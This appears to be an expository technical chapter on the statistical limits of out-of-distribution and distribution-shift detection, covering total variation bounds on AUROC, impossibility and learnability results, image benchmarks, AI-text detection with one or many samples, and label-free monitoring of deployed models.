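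Scientists can often simulate both the null and the alternative without being able to write down either distribution. They then have to decide which of the two simulators produced the real data. With $n$ simulated draws from each and $m$ real observations, the requirements for the discrete distributions with limited probabilities are, up to constants,

$$n \ge \frac{\sqrt k}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad nm \ge \frac{k}{\varepsilon^4} .$$

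Simulated data can therefore replace some of the real data. For a million categories and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a test with 100,000 simulated draws from each distribution needs 100,000 real observations, and a test with a million simulated draws from each needs 10,000. With 100 million simulated draws from each, which is enough to learn both distributions, the test needs 100 real observations, and further simulation does not reduce that number.

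## From 2021: detectors that judge one input at a time

The usual way to strengthen a weak test is to collect more data, but an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector often can't wait for more because it has to judge each input as it arrives. A system that reads medical scans, for example, has to check whether each scan is unlike its training data before it suggests a diagnosis. Such a detector is a test with a sample size of one, and its null is the distribution of ordinary inputs.

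### What a single input can reveal

With one observation, the bound on power becomes

$$\text{detection rate} \le \text{false-alarm rate} + \mathrm{TV},$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of one ordinary input and one OOD input. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives the same bound for software that tries to recognise AI-written text. If TV is 0.1, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% catches at most 15% of OOD inputs. It may catch far fewer. Shifting a normal mean by a quarter of a standard deviation gives a TV of 0.1, and the best test at that false-alarm rate catches only 8%.

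Most papers on detectors report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more anomalous score than a random ordinary one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC also equals the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Since the detection rate is at most $\alpha+\mathrm{TV}$ and can never exceed 1,

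$$\text{AUROC} \le \int_0^{1-\mathrm{TV}}(\alpha+\mathrm{TV})\,d\alpha + \int_{1-\mathrm{TV}}^1 1\,d\alpha = \frac12+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves this bound for any two distributions and shows that some pairs attain it. One such pair is the uniform distributions on the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 0.1 to 1.1. Their TV is 0.1, and ranking inputs by size gives an AUROC of 0.595, which equals the bound.

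The best possible detector also has an AUROC of at least $\frac12+\frac12\mathrm{TV}$. Its curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate is concave, and at one point it is TV above the diagonal that represents guessing. The area between the curve and the diagonal is therefore at least TV/2, the area of the triangle joining that point to the ends of the diagonal. At a TV of 0.1, the best AUROC is between 0.55 and 0.595. For the shifted normal mean it is 0.57.

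Turning the upper bound around gives the smallest distance that is compatible with a given score:

$$\mathrm{TV} \ge 1-\sqrt{2(1-\text{AUROC})}.$$

An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. A low AUROC does not imply that the distributions are close, because the score may be poor.

A detector with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the false-alarm rates people can tolerate. Suppose one input in a thousand is OOD, and a detector catches 90% of the OOD inputs with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Only about 2% of the inputs it flags are then OOD.

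### House numbers that looked more likely than the training images

An obvious way to build a detector is to model the distribution of ordinary inputs and flag any input with a low probability under the model. Deep generative models, which learn to produce images like those in a training set, seemed well suited to this because some can calculate the probability or density of any image.

In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that such models could fail badly. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to their training images. Models trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) likewise gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits (MNIST).

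Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, measured an AUROC of 0.097 for a model trained on clothing and tested on digits. That is much worse than guessing, but the score still separates the two kinds of image. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.903, so the TV between them is at least 0.56. However, someone who had seen only the clothing would not know to reverse the ranking.

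### Every score has a blind spot

Zhang and colleagues proved that this kind of failure is unavoidable for some alternatives, even if the detector has a perfect model of the null. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the score of input $x$. The proof constructs an alternative that the score cannot detect:

1. Put inputs with the same score into groups.
2. Within groups that contain more than one possible input, move some probability from some inputs to others, without changing the total probability of any group.
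3. The result is a new distribution of inputs, but the scores have exactly the same distribution as before.

The detector uses only the score, so at any threshold it flags inputs from the new distribution exactly as often as ordinary ones, and its AUROC is 0.5.

The argument requires groups with more than one possible input to have positive total probability under the null. A score that gave every input a different value would not meet this condition. But flagging inputs by their score requires a threshold, which divides all inputs into two groups, flagged and unflagged. Moving probability around within each group again leaves the detection rate equal to the false-alarm rate.

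When the score is the probability of an input under the null, each group is a *level set*, a set of equally probable inputs. Suppose the null is uniform over 1,000 images, and a broken camera sends one of them repeatedly. That image has the same probability under the null as the others, so its score is never unusual, even though the total variation distance between the camera's distribution and the null is 0.999. Comparing several inputs would reveal the fault immediately.

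Zhang and colleagues give two continuous examples. Under the null, an input has two independent standard normal coordinates, so its density depends only on its distance from the origin. One alternative changes the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two signs differ. The other moves every point to the diagonal line where the coordinates are equal, keeping its distance from the origin. Neither change affects the density score, but the first alternative is at TV 0.5 from the null and the second at TV 1. A detector that checked whether the two coordinates were equal would recognise the second alternative without error.

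Every detector fails if the total variation distance is small, but in these examples the distributions are far apart and a particular score fails. Another score can therefore succeed, though it will miss other distributions. Janssen's theorem also describes unavoidable weaknesses, but only against alternatives at a limited distance from the null.

Sometimes no single score works against both of two alternatives. For example, the signs always agree in one alternative and always differ in the other. Like the two opposite waves, these alternatives average to the null, so no detector that sees one input has a worst-case risk below 1 against the pair.

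In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) extended the proof to show that several different alternatives can have the same distribution of scores. A single score therefore cannot always identify the kind of shift, which matters if corrupted images should be discarded but new kinds of object should lead to retraining. With CIFAR-10 as the null, they found that common detectors separated ordinary images from OOD ones well but were much worse at identifying the source of an OOD image. They propose calculating many statistics as the input passes through a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. This can shrink the blind spots, but the proof still applies to inputs that agree on all the statistics.

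### The dispute over typical sets

Researchers disagreed about why generative models assigned higher likelihoods to the wrong images. One explanation relied on the fact that the most probable outcome of a distribution can be very unlike its usual outcomes. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which has a probability of only $3\times10^{-13}$. It is about $8\times10^{11}$ times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads, but so many sequences have roughly 75 heads that nearly all samples are of that kind. Those sequences form the *typical set*.

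Images of house numbers might similarly have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images without ever appearing in a sample. Nalisnick et al. and others therefore proposed flagging inputs whose log probability is unusually high or unusually low. This test would flag 100 heads, which a test for low probability alone never does.

Zhang and colleagues object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If we swap one of its 75-head sequences for the sequence of 100 heads, the new set has the same size and a higher total probability. Being small and probable therefore cannot be a reason to prefer the typical set. It is distinctive because its members are nearly equally probable, but Zhang and colleagues see no reason why that should matter for detection.

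Neither side can be right in general, because the Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that the best set to flag depends on the alternative, and neither method specifies one. Flagging low-probability inputs is the best test against an alternative that makes every input equally likely. If the alternative is a jammed machine that always reports heads, the best test flags 100 heads, with a false alarm probability of $3\times10^{-13}$.

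Their second objection concerns *support*, roughly the set of inputs that a distribution can produce. If house numbers had a high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, the two supports would overlap, and Zhang and colleagues argue that perfect detection would then be impossible. Their own diagonal example is a counterexample, because every point on the diagonal has positive density under the null, yet checking for equal coordinates is a perfect test. The proposition holds when both distributions have densities. In general, perfect detection is impossible exactly when the TV is below 1.

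When distributions overlap, a wrong model of the null can also detect better than the true one. Zhang and colleagues treated a trained generative model as the true distribution and trained a second, smaller model on 40,000 of its images. The second model fit noticeably worse, but it separated those images from photographs of celebrities with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true model.

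*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example. Ordinary inputs are normal with mean 0, OOD inputs are normal with mean 2, and both have variance 1. The true null density gives an AUROC of 0.86, because large negative inputs also have low density. A model with the wrong mean, far below zero, ranks larger inputs as more anomalous and gives the best possible AUROC, 0.92. Such results follow directly from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, since the best score is a ratio of two densities and the null density is only one of them, although Zhang and colleagues take such results as a reason to doubt that the supports overlap.

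Zhang and colleagues prefer model error as the explanation. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with unlimited samples, so a correct model would give such images no probability. They acknowledge that this assumption cannot be tested.

A very small model error can be enough to make detection fail. Suppose the null is uniform over a million images and 100 other images are OOD. A model that wrongly moves one ten-thousandth of the total probability to those 100 images makes each of them slightly more probable than any ordinary image. Its AUROC is 0, yet 99.99% of the images it generates are correct, and its average log likelihood is worse by only 0.0001. The same may happen with real images, because there are far fewer smooth images, such as digits, than textured ones.

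To test whether the models themselves could detect better, Zhang and colleagues trained one to give high likelihoods to clothing and low likelihoods to digits. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log likelihood of clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. So a good model of clothing can also be a good detector of digits. But the training used examples of the alternative, so the result doesn't show how to find such a model from clothing alone.

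### Learning from ordinary examples alone

A designer usually has a sample of ordinary inputs but does not fully know the null distribution, and has few or no examples of the OOD inputs that will arrive later. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when a learning algorithm in this position can approach the best possible detector as the number of ordinary examples grows. They require one algorithm to succeed for every pair of ordinary and OOD distributions in some set.

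If the set contains all pairs, they prove that no algorithm can do this, whether they measure success by the probability of error or by AUROC. To see why, let ordinary inputs be uniform between 0 and 1, and let OOD inputs be uniform on either the lower or the upper half. If the designer knew which half, the best AUROC would be 0.75. But the ordinary examples are the same in both cases, so the designer can't learn the half from them. Any score's AUROCs against the two alternatives average 0.5, because an equal mixture of the two alternatives is the ordinary distribution.

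Overlap causes the difficulty in this example, but learning can also fail without it. In supervised learning, where the training data include examples of every class, an algorithm can learn if it chooses from a set of rules with a finite *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the set is. Fang and colleagues show that a finite VC dimension is not enough for OOD detection, even when the supports are disjoint. For fully connected neural networks, learning over all pairs with disjoint supports is possible only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy that condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10.

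They also prove that if there are only finitely many possible ordinary distributions on a bounded space, learning is possible exactly when, for each ordinary distribution, a single rule can be nearly optimal both on its inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. They conclude that the theory supports detecting images whose content and style clearly differ from the training data, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

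Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use a weaker standard of learnability. They let the required number of examples depend on the unknown distributions, as long as the algorithm eventually stops and its detector is accurate with high probability. Even by this standard, disjoint supports do not guarantee that OOD detection is learnable.

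To see why, suppose an algorithm succeeds when ordinary inputs are uniform between 0 and 0.5. After, say, 1,000 examples, it stops and accepts almost the whole interval. Now suppose ordinary inputs instead take one of a trillion values scattered at random over the same interval, and the OOD input is always one other value in that interval. The supports are disjoint, so the TV is 1. But 1,000 ordinary examples will almost certainly contain no repeats and look just like a uniform sample, so the algorithm will again accept almost the whole interval and probably miss the OOD input.

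Garov and Chaudhuri also show that if half of the inputs at test time are OOD, every algorithm has an expected error rate of at least 25% for some pair of distributions with disjoint supports. A related construction disproves a conjecture in an earlier version of Fang and colleagues' work that a finite VC dimension would be enough whenever the set of rules contains a perfect one.

The table summarises what Garov and Chaudhuri prove under different assumptions.

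| Assumption | Can an algorithm learn? | Does one sample size work for all cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| A gap of known size between the supports | Yes | Only if ordinary inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| Disjoint supports, and one of the distributions has a smooth density | Yes | Only if ordinary inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| Disjoint supports, and the ordinary support is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
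| The same, and ordinary inputs have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

With a known gap $\tau$, the detector can accept every input within distance $\tau$ of a training example. This rule never misses an OOD input, and as examples accumulate it accepts nearly all ordinary ones. A smooth OOD density has a similar effect to a gap. It is zero on the ordinary support and can only rise gradually away from it, so few OOD inputs lie very close to ordinary ones. If the ordinary density is smooth instead, the detector can estimate it and accept inputs where it is high enough.

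A convex support contains every point between any two of its points. The detector can therefore safely accept everything inside the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex set containing them. This fails if nearly all ordinary inputs lie exactly on a circle, because the hull of finitely many points on a circle contains no other points of the circle. Requiring the distribution to have a density rules out that case, but the detector can still need arbitrarily many examples if the distribution is concentrated near the circle.

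Learning in this sense can still require an impractical amount of data. Suppose ordinary inputs are uniform on the unit cube in ten dimensions and the gap is 0.1. A ball of that radius has a volume of $2.6\times10^{-10}$, so a million training examples allow the detector to accept at most 0.026% of ordinary inputs. It would need about two billion to accept half. Practical detectors therefore need much stronger assumptions about how inputs resemble one another, usually built in through a trained network.

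### Detectors that reuse a classifier

Many detectors calculate a score from the internal features or outputs of a network trained to classify ordinary inputs. A common feature-based score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the centre of the nearest class, allowing for the spread of the features. A common output-based score is the highest probability that the network gives to any class.

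One of these scores measures whether an input has unusual features, and the other measures whether the network's prediction among the known classes is uncertain. Li and colleagues argue that neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution. A network trained only to distinguish cats from aeroplanes and trucks need not learn the features that distinguish cats from dogs. When Li and colleagues trained such a network and tested it on images of dogs, the Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537.

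A classifier can be unsure about ordinary inputs and confident about OOD ones. Some ordinary photographs contain objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure about them. Output-based scores separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 image classifiers, detectors with a false-alarm rate of 5% caught fewer than 40% of OOD images on average. For a language model that classified the relationship between two sentences with 96% accuracy, the same kind of detector caught less than 5% of examples from another dataset for the same task, which is no better than guessing.

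To separate the effect of the score from that of the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ordinary and OOD images. Even with features from a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set of images stayed below 0.95. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. But the experiment only tests a linear classifier, and a more flexible one might find further differences.

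They also kept only the feature directions that worked best for detecting a particular set of OOD images, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. The directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others, so no single choice could be recommended in advance.

Adding an "other" class had the same weakness. One network learned to distinguish keyboards and porcupines from an "other" class of cups and skyscrapers. It then recognised bottles and cans as "other" but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. Training a network to be uncertain about a large set of outliers improved detection on most of the sets tested, but cut its accuracy on altered versions of ordinary images by more than ten percentage points.

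Li and colleagues want detectors to estimate the probability that an input came from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the likelihood ratio, which here is the OOD density divided by the ordinary density. Their criticism of existing scores is convincing, but the probability they recommend has no definite value until someone specifies how OOD inputs are distributed.

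### Near and far benchmarks

Researchers usually evaluate detectors on a few fixed datasets. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes the OpenOOD benchmark, which can use ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the ordinary data. The benchmark then divides the OOD images into *near* datasets (SSB-hard and NINCO), which are more similar to ImageNet, and *far* datasets (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O), which are less similar.

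*TINS* (2026), *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) and *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) report recent scores. For each dataset, the table lists the highest AUROC in these papers and the smallest TV that could produce it, ignoring sampling error.

| OOD images | Group | AUROC | Paper | Smallest possible TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 0.81 | *TINS* | 0.39 |
| NINCO | Near | 0.89 | *Don't Replace, Complement* | 0.52 |
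| OpenImage-O | Far | 0.94 | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | 0.64 |
| Textures | Far | 0.97 | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | 0.74 |
| iNaturalist | Far | 0.999 | *TINS* | 0.96 |

All these alternatives, including the near group, are far from the null in total variation. "Near" describes the images' content or appearance. If the total variation distance had been 0.1, no detector could have scored above 0.595.

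Individual scores can still fail on distant alternatives. In one comparison in *Don't Replace, Complement*, two scores computed from the same network's outputs had AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.84 on Textures. An AUROC of 0.84 implies a TV of at least 0.43, so closeness cannot explain why the other score did no better than guessing. Similarly, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists detectors whose average AUROC on the near group ranges from 0.39 to 0.80.

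A harder benchmark comes from errors in ImageNet. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found 655 images in ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb labelled "electric ray". At a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, every combination of model and detector they tried also accepted at least 51% of these images. With the strongest network, the best detector's miss rate was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO.

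The difficulty lies in what the networks and scores pick up, and does not show that the images are close to the null in total variation. Human annotators, with help from AI-generated descriptions and reverse image search, agreed on a specific class outside ImageNet for each image. The dataset also shows that "OOD" has two meanings. These images do not belong to any of the classes, but they make up 1.3% of the original validation set, so flagging them is a false alarm if that set is the null.

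### Do good scores contradict the theorems?

The impossibility theorems limit what a detector can guarantee against every alternative in a large set, so they do not contradict good scores on a benchmark, which tests only a handful of alternatives. Those alternatives must be far from the null for detectors to score as well as they do. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a gap between ordinary and OOD inputs.

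Many detectors also use more information about the alternative than the learning theorems allow. Most of the networks that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested had been trained on other large image collections before learning the ImageNet classes, and those collections may contain objects like the ones the networks later had to flag. Some detectors for models that connect images with text compare each image with a list of words for things outside the known classes.

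Tuning on OOD data gives detectors a further advantage. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted detectors with examples of OOD images. The usual check tests them on new images from the same OOD datasets, while a stricter check tests them on an OOD dataset left out of fitting entirely. Lee and Kang compared both results with a score that uses no OOD examples.

| Ordinary data | No OOD examples | Fitted, familiar OOD datasets | Fitted, unfamiliar OOD dataset |
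|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 0.891 | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.808 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

The fitted detector in this table is a linear rule that uses the network's features. On ImageNet, about three quarters of its improvement disappeared when it was tested on an OOD dataset that was not used for fitting. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the fitted detector did worse than one that used no OOD examples. The fitted detector had largely learned to recognise particular datasets. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate the measured improvement in this way, so a small amount of tuning can be harmless.

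These results also help to identify why a detector fails. An AUROC of 0.945 after fitting means that the average TV between CIFAR-100 and the OOD datasets is at least 0.67. A detector that scores 0.747 on an unfamiliar dataset therefore fails because it lacks information about which differences to look for, not because the images are too close to the null. If a fitted classifier also scores near 0.5, that failure alone cannot show whether the distributions are close or the classifier missed a difference that another could find.

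## Up to 2026: detecting shift from batches and streams of inputs

Judging each input separately ignores the evidence in the others. Suppose a detector's scores are normal with variance 1, with mean 0 for ordinary inputs and mean 1 for OOD ones. A single score gives an AUROC of only 0.76. But if all the inputs in a batch come from the same source, we can identify that source from the average of 11 scores with both error probabilities below 0.05. Pooling helps much less when only a few inputs in the batch are unusual, and it doesn't help at all for some kinds of shift.

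### When only some inputs are unusual

Let $P$ be the distribution of ordinary inputs, $Q$ the distribution of OOD inputs, and $\varepsilon$ the share of inputs that are OOD. Each input then comes from the mixture $(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$. This differs from $P$ by $\varepsilon(Q-P)$, so

$$\mathrm{TV}\big((1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q,\;P\big) = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

If one input in a thousand is OOD, the distance per input is at most 0.001, even if $P$ and $Q$ do not overlap.

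The number of inputs needed depends on how much OOD and ordinary inputs overlap. In the easiest case, all OOD inputs fall in a known region that ordinary inputs never reach, so a single input there is proof and the test never raises a false alarm. A batch of $n$ inputs contains no OOD inputs with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-n\varepsilon}$, which falls to 0.05 at about $n = 3/\varepsilon$, or 3,000 inputs for $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

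If ordinary inputs sometimes fall in the region too, random variation in their number can make the OOD ones hard to detect. The OOD inputs raise the count by an amount proportional to $n\varepsilon$, while the count's standard deviation grows like $\sqrt n$. The required $n$ is therefore proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. The table gives the approximate batch size needed for a test with level 0.05 and power 0.95. The test counts flagged inputs, using a detector that flags 90% of OOD inputs.

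| Detector's false-alarm rate per input | 1% of inputs OOD | 0.1% of inputs OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 330 | 3,300 |
| 0.1% | 630 | 19,000 |
| 1% | 1,900 | 141,000 |
| 5% | 7,700 | 717,000 |

A share ten times smaller requires ten times as many inputs in the top row and almost a hundred times as many in the bottom row.

These figures hold only if the detector's false-alarm rate is known exactly. In the bottom right case, the OOD inputs raise the expected proportion of flagged inputs from 5% to 5.085%. If the true false-alarm rate were 5.1% instead of 5%, the test would reject almost every batch of ordinary inputs.

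When the distributions overlap in this way, the number of inputs needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ whatever the statistic, because the chi-square divergence of the mixture from the null is $\varepsilon^2$ times that of $Q$ from $P$. For the normal scores with means 0 and 1, the best test needs about 6.3 million inputs to detect an OOD share of 0.1%. Rare inputs with more extreme scores are easier to detect, as the detection boundary for sparse mixtures describes.

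### Events too rare to appear

No analysis of a batch can find an event that did not occur in it. If something happens once in 100,000 inputs, the probability that 10,000 inputs contain at least one case is

$$1-(1-0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.095.$$

The other 90.5% of batches contain only ordinary inputs, and a test with level 0.05 rejects at most 5% of them. Its power is therefore at most 0.14, even if it rejects every batch that contains a case. A batch must have about 300,000 inputs for a 95% chance of containing at least one case.

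A batch with no cases is also weak evidence that the event is very rare. After 10,000 inputs with no cases, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the true rate in this example.

If OOD and ordinary inputs have the same distribution of scores, collecting more independent scores does not help a test tell them apart. The test needs other information about the inputs.

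### One text or many

The amount of available text is central to a dispute about whether AI-written text is reliably detectable. In 2023, Vinu Sadasivan and colleagues argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that detection becomes harder as language models improve. Their argument rests on the AUROC bound, which falls as the TV between human and AI text shrinks. A detector with a false-alarm rate below 1% and a detection rate above 90% requires a TV above 0.89.

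The argument assumes that better models produce text closer to human writing in TV. To support this, the researchers trained networks of several sizes on artificial sequences for which they could calculate the TV exactly, and found that the TV was smaller for larger networks. For real text, they sorted tokens (words or parts of words) into five groups and compared the sequences of groups in human-written web text with those in the output of GPT-2, an early language model. The estimated TV was smaller for larger versions of GPT-2. But replacing tokens with their groups hides most differences between texts, so the estimates could fall while the true TV stayed high.

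Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector can often use many texts from one source, such as all the posts of a social media account. If the TV for one text is $\delta$ and the texts are independent, about $1/\delta^2$ of them are enough. This follows from the product rule for Hellinger distance. Since $H^2 \ge \delta^2/2$, the smallest sum of the two error probabilities is at most

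$$(1-H^2)^n \le e^{-n\delta^2/2}.$$

For $\delta = 0.1$, 461 texts are always enough to bring the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates down to 0.1, but far fewer may be enough for some kinds of difference. A shift in a normal score requires 172 texts. If one AI text in ten contains a phrase that no human would write, 22 are enough. Chakraborty and colleagues present $1/\delta^2$ as the number of samples required, but the phrase example needs only on the order of $1/\delta$.

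In one of their experiments, a simple classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.73 with one passage and 0.97 with two from the same source. If the scores were normally distributed, adding an equally informative, independent score from a second passage would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81. The two-passage classifier also had a different training set, so the extra passage may not explain the whole improvement. In other experiments, the AUROC of ready-made detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as passages became longer. Paraphrasing the AI text lowered performance by about 15%, but longer passages still helped. A survey published later that year, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), also concluded that more samples make detection much more feasible.

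More text helps less if its parts are not independent. Suppose an AI system chooses a style before writing each document, and 80% of the time that style exactly matches human writing. The TV between human and AI documents is then at most 0.2, however long the documents are. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) notes that longer text may contain more evidence, but that the TV formula alone does not guarantee that the error approaches zero. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent texts, where the number of texts needed for detection grows with the strength of the dependence and the size of the dependent groups.

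Someone trying to avoid detection can also reduce $\delta$. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) analyses a process that repeatedly rewrites a text to bring it closer to human writing. In its model, the number of rewriting steps grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy, so making the total variation distance ten times smaller takes a fixed number of extra steps, but about 100 times as many human texts to calibrate the process. The detector may then need 100 times as many texts from the same source.

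The limit on a single sample still applies to a teacher with one essay from a student. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* notes that the $1/\delta^2$ result assumes known distributions and independent samples. Human writing is also a composite null, because students from different groups write differently and the false-alarm rate has to be acceptable for all of them. The two sides of the dispute do not contradict each other, because detection can be unreliable for one essay and reliable for an account with hundreds of independent posts.

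### How large a window, and how long a wait

With images from drones, the batch is usually a *window* of consecutive inputs. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three networks to classify aerial photographs from one collection and then applied them to two others, using only classes that the collections shared. The networks' accuracy fell from around 98% to between 84% and 93%. Almansour and Tonguz then used standard two-sample tests to compare the networks' features for windows of 16, 32 or 64 new images with those for the original collection.

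Detection generally improved with larger windows, but it also depended on the test. For one network and one of the new collections, a Cramér-von Mises test detected the shift consistently even with windows of 16 images, whereas a test based on Hellinger distance rarely detected it with small windows. The detection rate covers only windows of shifted images, so it does not measure how often a test raises a false alarm.

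Six detectors that judged one image at a time had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77 on the same shift. If their scores were normal with equal variances, averaging the scores of 10 to 18 images would bring both error probabilities down to 0.05. This helps explain why testing a window of images can work well when testing single images does not. The experiment was an easy case, because every image in a shifted window came from the new collection. If only one image in 20 did, the average score would change by a twentieth as much, and a test based on the average would need about 400 times as many images.

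Larger windows also take longer to fill. A drone that takes a picture every ten seconds needs almost three minutes to collect 16 images and almost eleven to collect 64. Almansour and Tonguz note that this wait and the time needed to run each test both add to the delay, but they measured only the running time because the wait depends on the application.

### Monitoring a model without labels

The owner of a deployed model usually wants to know whether its predictions have become less accurate. Checking this directly requires the correct answers, called labels, which may be expensive or arrive months later. Several methods therefore look for signs of failure in the inputs and the model's responses to them.

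Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between models. Their method, D3M, has three stages:

1. Train a network whose last layer represents a probability distribution over classifiers, instead of a single one.
2. Take a batch of ordinary inputs, draw many sets of predictions from that distribution, and record the largest proportion of inputs on which any set disagrees with the main model. Repeat this for many batches.
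3. Calculate the same number for a batch of new inputs, and raise an alarm if it is unusually high compared with the ordinary batches.

D3M uses the idea that classifiers that agree on familiar inputs often disagree on unfamiliar ones. The table gives its average detection rates, with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, for three shifts that reduce accuracy.

| Shift | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
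|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease data from other hospitals | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| New photographs meant to resemble CIFAR-10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Results for the heart disease data varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33 at 50 inputs, so the apparent drop between 10 and 20 inputs may be noise. Detectron, an older method, did better in six of the nine cases, but it needs the training data and further training every time it checks a batch.

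The same team also tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. When trained on records from before 2018, the model lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. The team also trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52, then tested it on increasing shares of patients from other age groups. Its accuracy dropped substantially when the share was large, and both D3M and the methods it was compared with detected the change.

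### Shifts that leave the inputs unchanged

In a *concept shift*, the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes. For example, a rise in interest rates may cause more borrowers to default even if the distribution of loan applications stays the same. A model that predicts defaults from those applications then becomes less accurate.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, created an extreme version of this problem for a tabular foundation model. Such a model has learned from millions of artificial tables and makes predictions for a new table from labelled example rows, without further training. The researchers swapped the correct labels of the test data according to a fixed rule and left the inputs unchanged. Accuracy fell by between 52 and 98 percentage points on ten datasets. On nine of them, the AUROC of their monitor, CALD, stayed within 0.03 of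 its value without any shift. On the tenth, a forest cover dataset, it rose from 0.57 to 0.79 because their sampling of the test data had also slightly changed the inputs.

No other label-free monitor could have done better on the nine datasets. The joint distribution of an input $x$ and its label $y$ is

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x),$$

and a pure concept shift changes only $p(y\mid x)$. A label-free monitor can use the inputs, the model's predictions, its confidence and its disagreement with other models, but all of these depend only on the inputs, apart from any random numbers used in the calculation. Their distribution is therefore the same before and after the shift. The TV between two samples of inputs is 0 at every sample size, so the power of any test equals its level.

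A few labels are enough to detect a large drop in accuracy, but a small drop takes many more. If accuracy falls from 90% to 38%, a test that checks eight labelled inputs and reports a drop when the model is wrong on three or more has both error probabilities below 0.04. Detecting a fall from 95% to 93% with both error probabilities at 0.05 takes about 1,500 labels.

A change in class proportions may be detectable without labels, because it can change the distribution of inputs. In the same experiments, CALD detected such changes with an AUROC of at least 0.92 on seven of the ten datasets. On two of the others, inputs from different classes looked so alike that changing the proportions barely affected the input distribution.

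### Testing only for harmful shifts

When the relationship between inputs and labels stays fixed, harm and TV are related. Suppose each input has one correct label, and let $M$ be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. If the input distribution changes from $P$ to $Q$, the loss of accuracy is

$$Q(M)-P(M) \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

A shift with a TV of 0.02 can therefore reduce accuracy by at most two percentage points. But a large shift can be harmless if it leaves the probability of $M$ unchanged. Identifying $M$ requires labels, so a label-free monitor cannot always distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

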